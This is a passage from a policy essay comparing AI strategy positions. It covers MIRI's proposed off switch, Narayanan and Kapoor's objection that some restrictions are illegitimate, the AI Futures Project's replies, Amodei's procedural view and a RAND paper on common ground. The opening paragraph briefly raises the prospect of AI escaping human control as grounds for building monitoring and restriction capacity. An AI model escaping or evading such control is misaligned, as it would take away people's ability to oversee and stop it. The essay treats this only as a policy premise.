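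MIRI argues that humanity might not want to wait for a warning, because none is guaranteed before a calamity. This is an argument about beliefs. MIRI's off switch also resembles radical optionality, since both require governments to build the means of monitoring and restricting AI before everyone agrees that they are needed. Barnett and Scher point out that the off switch would also help against terrorism and international instability, so people who doubt that AI will escape control still have a reason to want it. Supporters of the two proposals could work on the same institutions for years before they had to agree on whether to use them.

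### Disputes that neither swap resolves

Some strategists object to a policy regardless of its expected results. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say an intervention is "extraordinary" and needs stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures.

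They cite history as a warning. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. It later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Officials who foresaw only its criminal uses would have badly misjudged the technology.

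In a payoff table, an objection of this kind removes an option. If a government has a credence of 0.6 in a high ceiling but considers Restrict illegitimate, neither a higher credence nor a different rule would make Restrict available. Prepare also has no purpose if later restrictions would be just as illegitimate, because the government would give up 2 points for a law it could never use.

The AI Futures Project questions whether Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle consistently. The two want governments to prevent AI from entrenching discrimination, yet reasonable people also dispute the beliefs behind such rules. The challenge is fair because almost every regulation rests on a belief that some reasonable people reject. The principle therefore has to account for how controversial the belief is and how coercive the regulation is.

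A better procedure could answer part of the objection. Amodei wants government to be able to block dangerous models, but only through a well-defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary and secretive judgements (quoted by Lifland). Such a process would address the complaint about bypassing democratic procedures, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to restricting a company for harm that has not happened. Evidence of the danger might, since a restriction becomes less controversial as more people accept the danger.

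How far ahead to plan is also partly a question of values. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning beyond the world of normal technology, since people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project answers that even a problem decades away would affect our children, and points to climate change and antibiotic resistance, which earlier generations acted on too late. The two camps could agree that nothing dangerous will happen within ten years and still disagree about what to do now, because the AI Futures Project also cares about what happens in thirty years.

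### RAND's diagnosis

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised arguments into work on concrete strategies. A Fudan University commentary on the paper, also titled *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as an existential threat. The RAND researchers argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, and that each depends on the other. People must be able to live alongside AI systems and keep meaningful control over their own lives, and the major powers must keep their rivalry stable enough for anyone to build such a society.

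This is a useful correction to the debate about whether to go faster or slower, because speed matters only for its effect on goals such as these. Most of the strategists in the table could accept both goals and still choose different policies. MIRI would say that stability requires a halt, while Amodei fears that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Agreeing on the goal would not resolve these rival predictions about what other countries would do.

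The diagnosis would be easier to act on if the camps scored the same detailed proposal, such as a particular licensing law, under each ceiling. They could then see whether they disagreed about how well the law would work, how likely each ceiling is, how much risk to accept, or whether the state should be allowed to pass such a law. Further research on AI and its regulation could answer only the first two questions.
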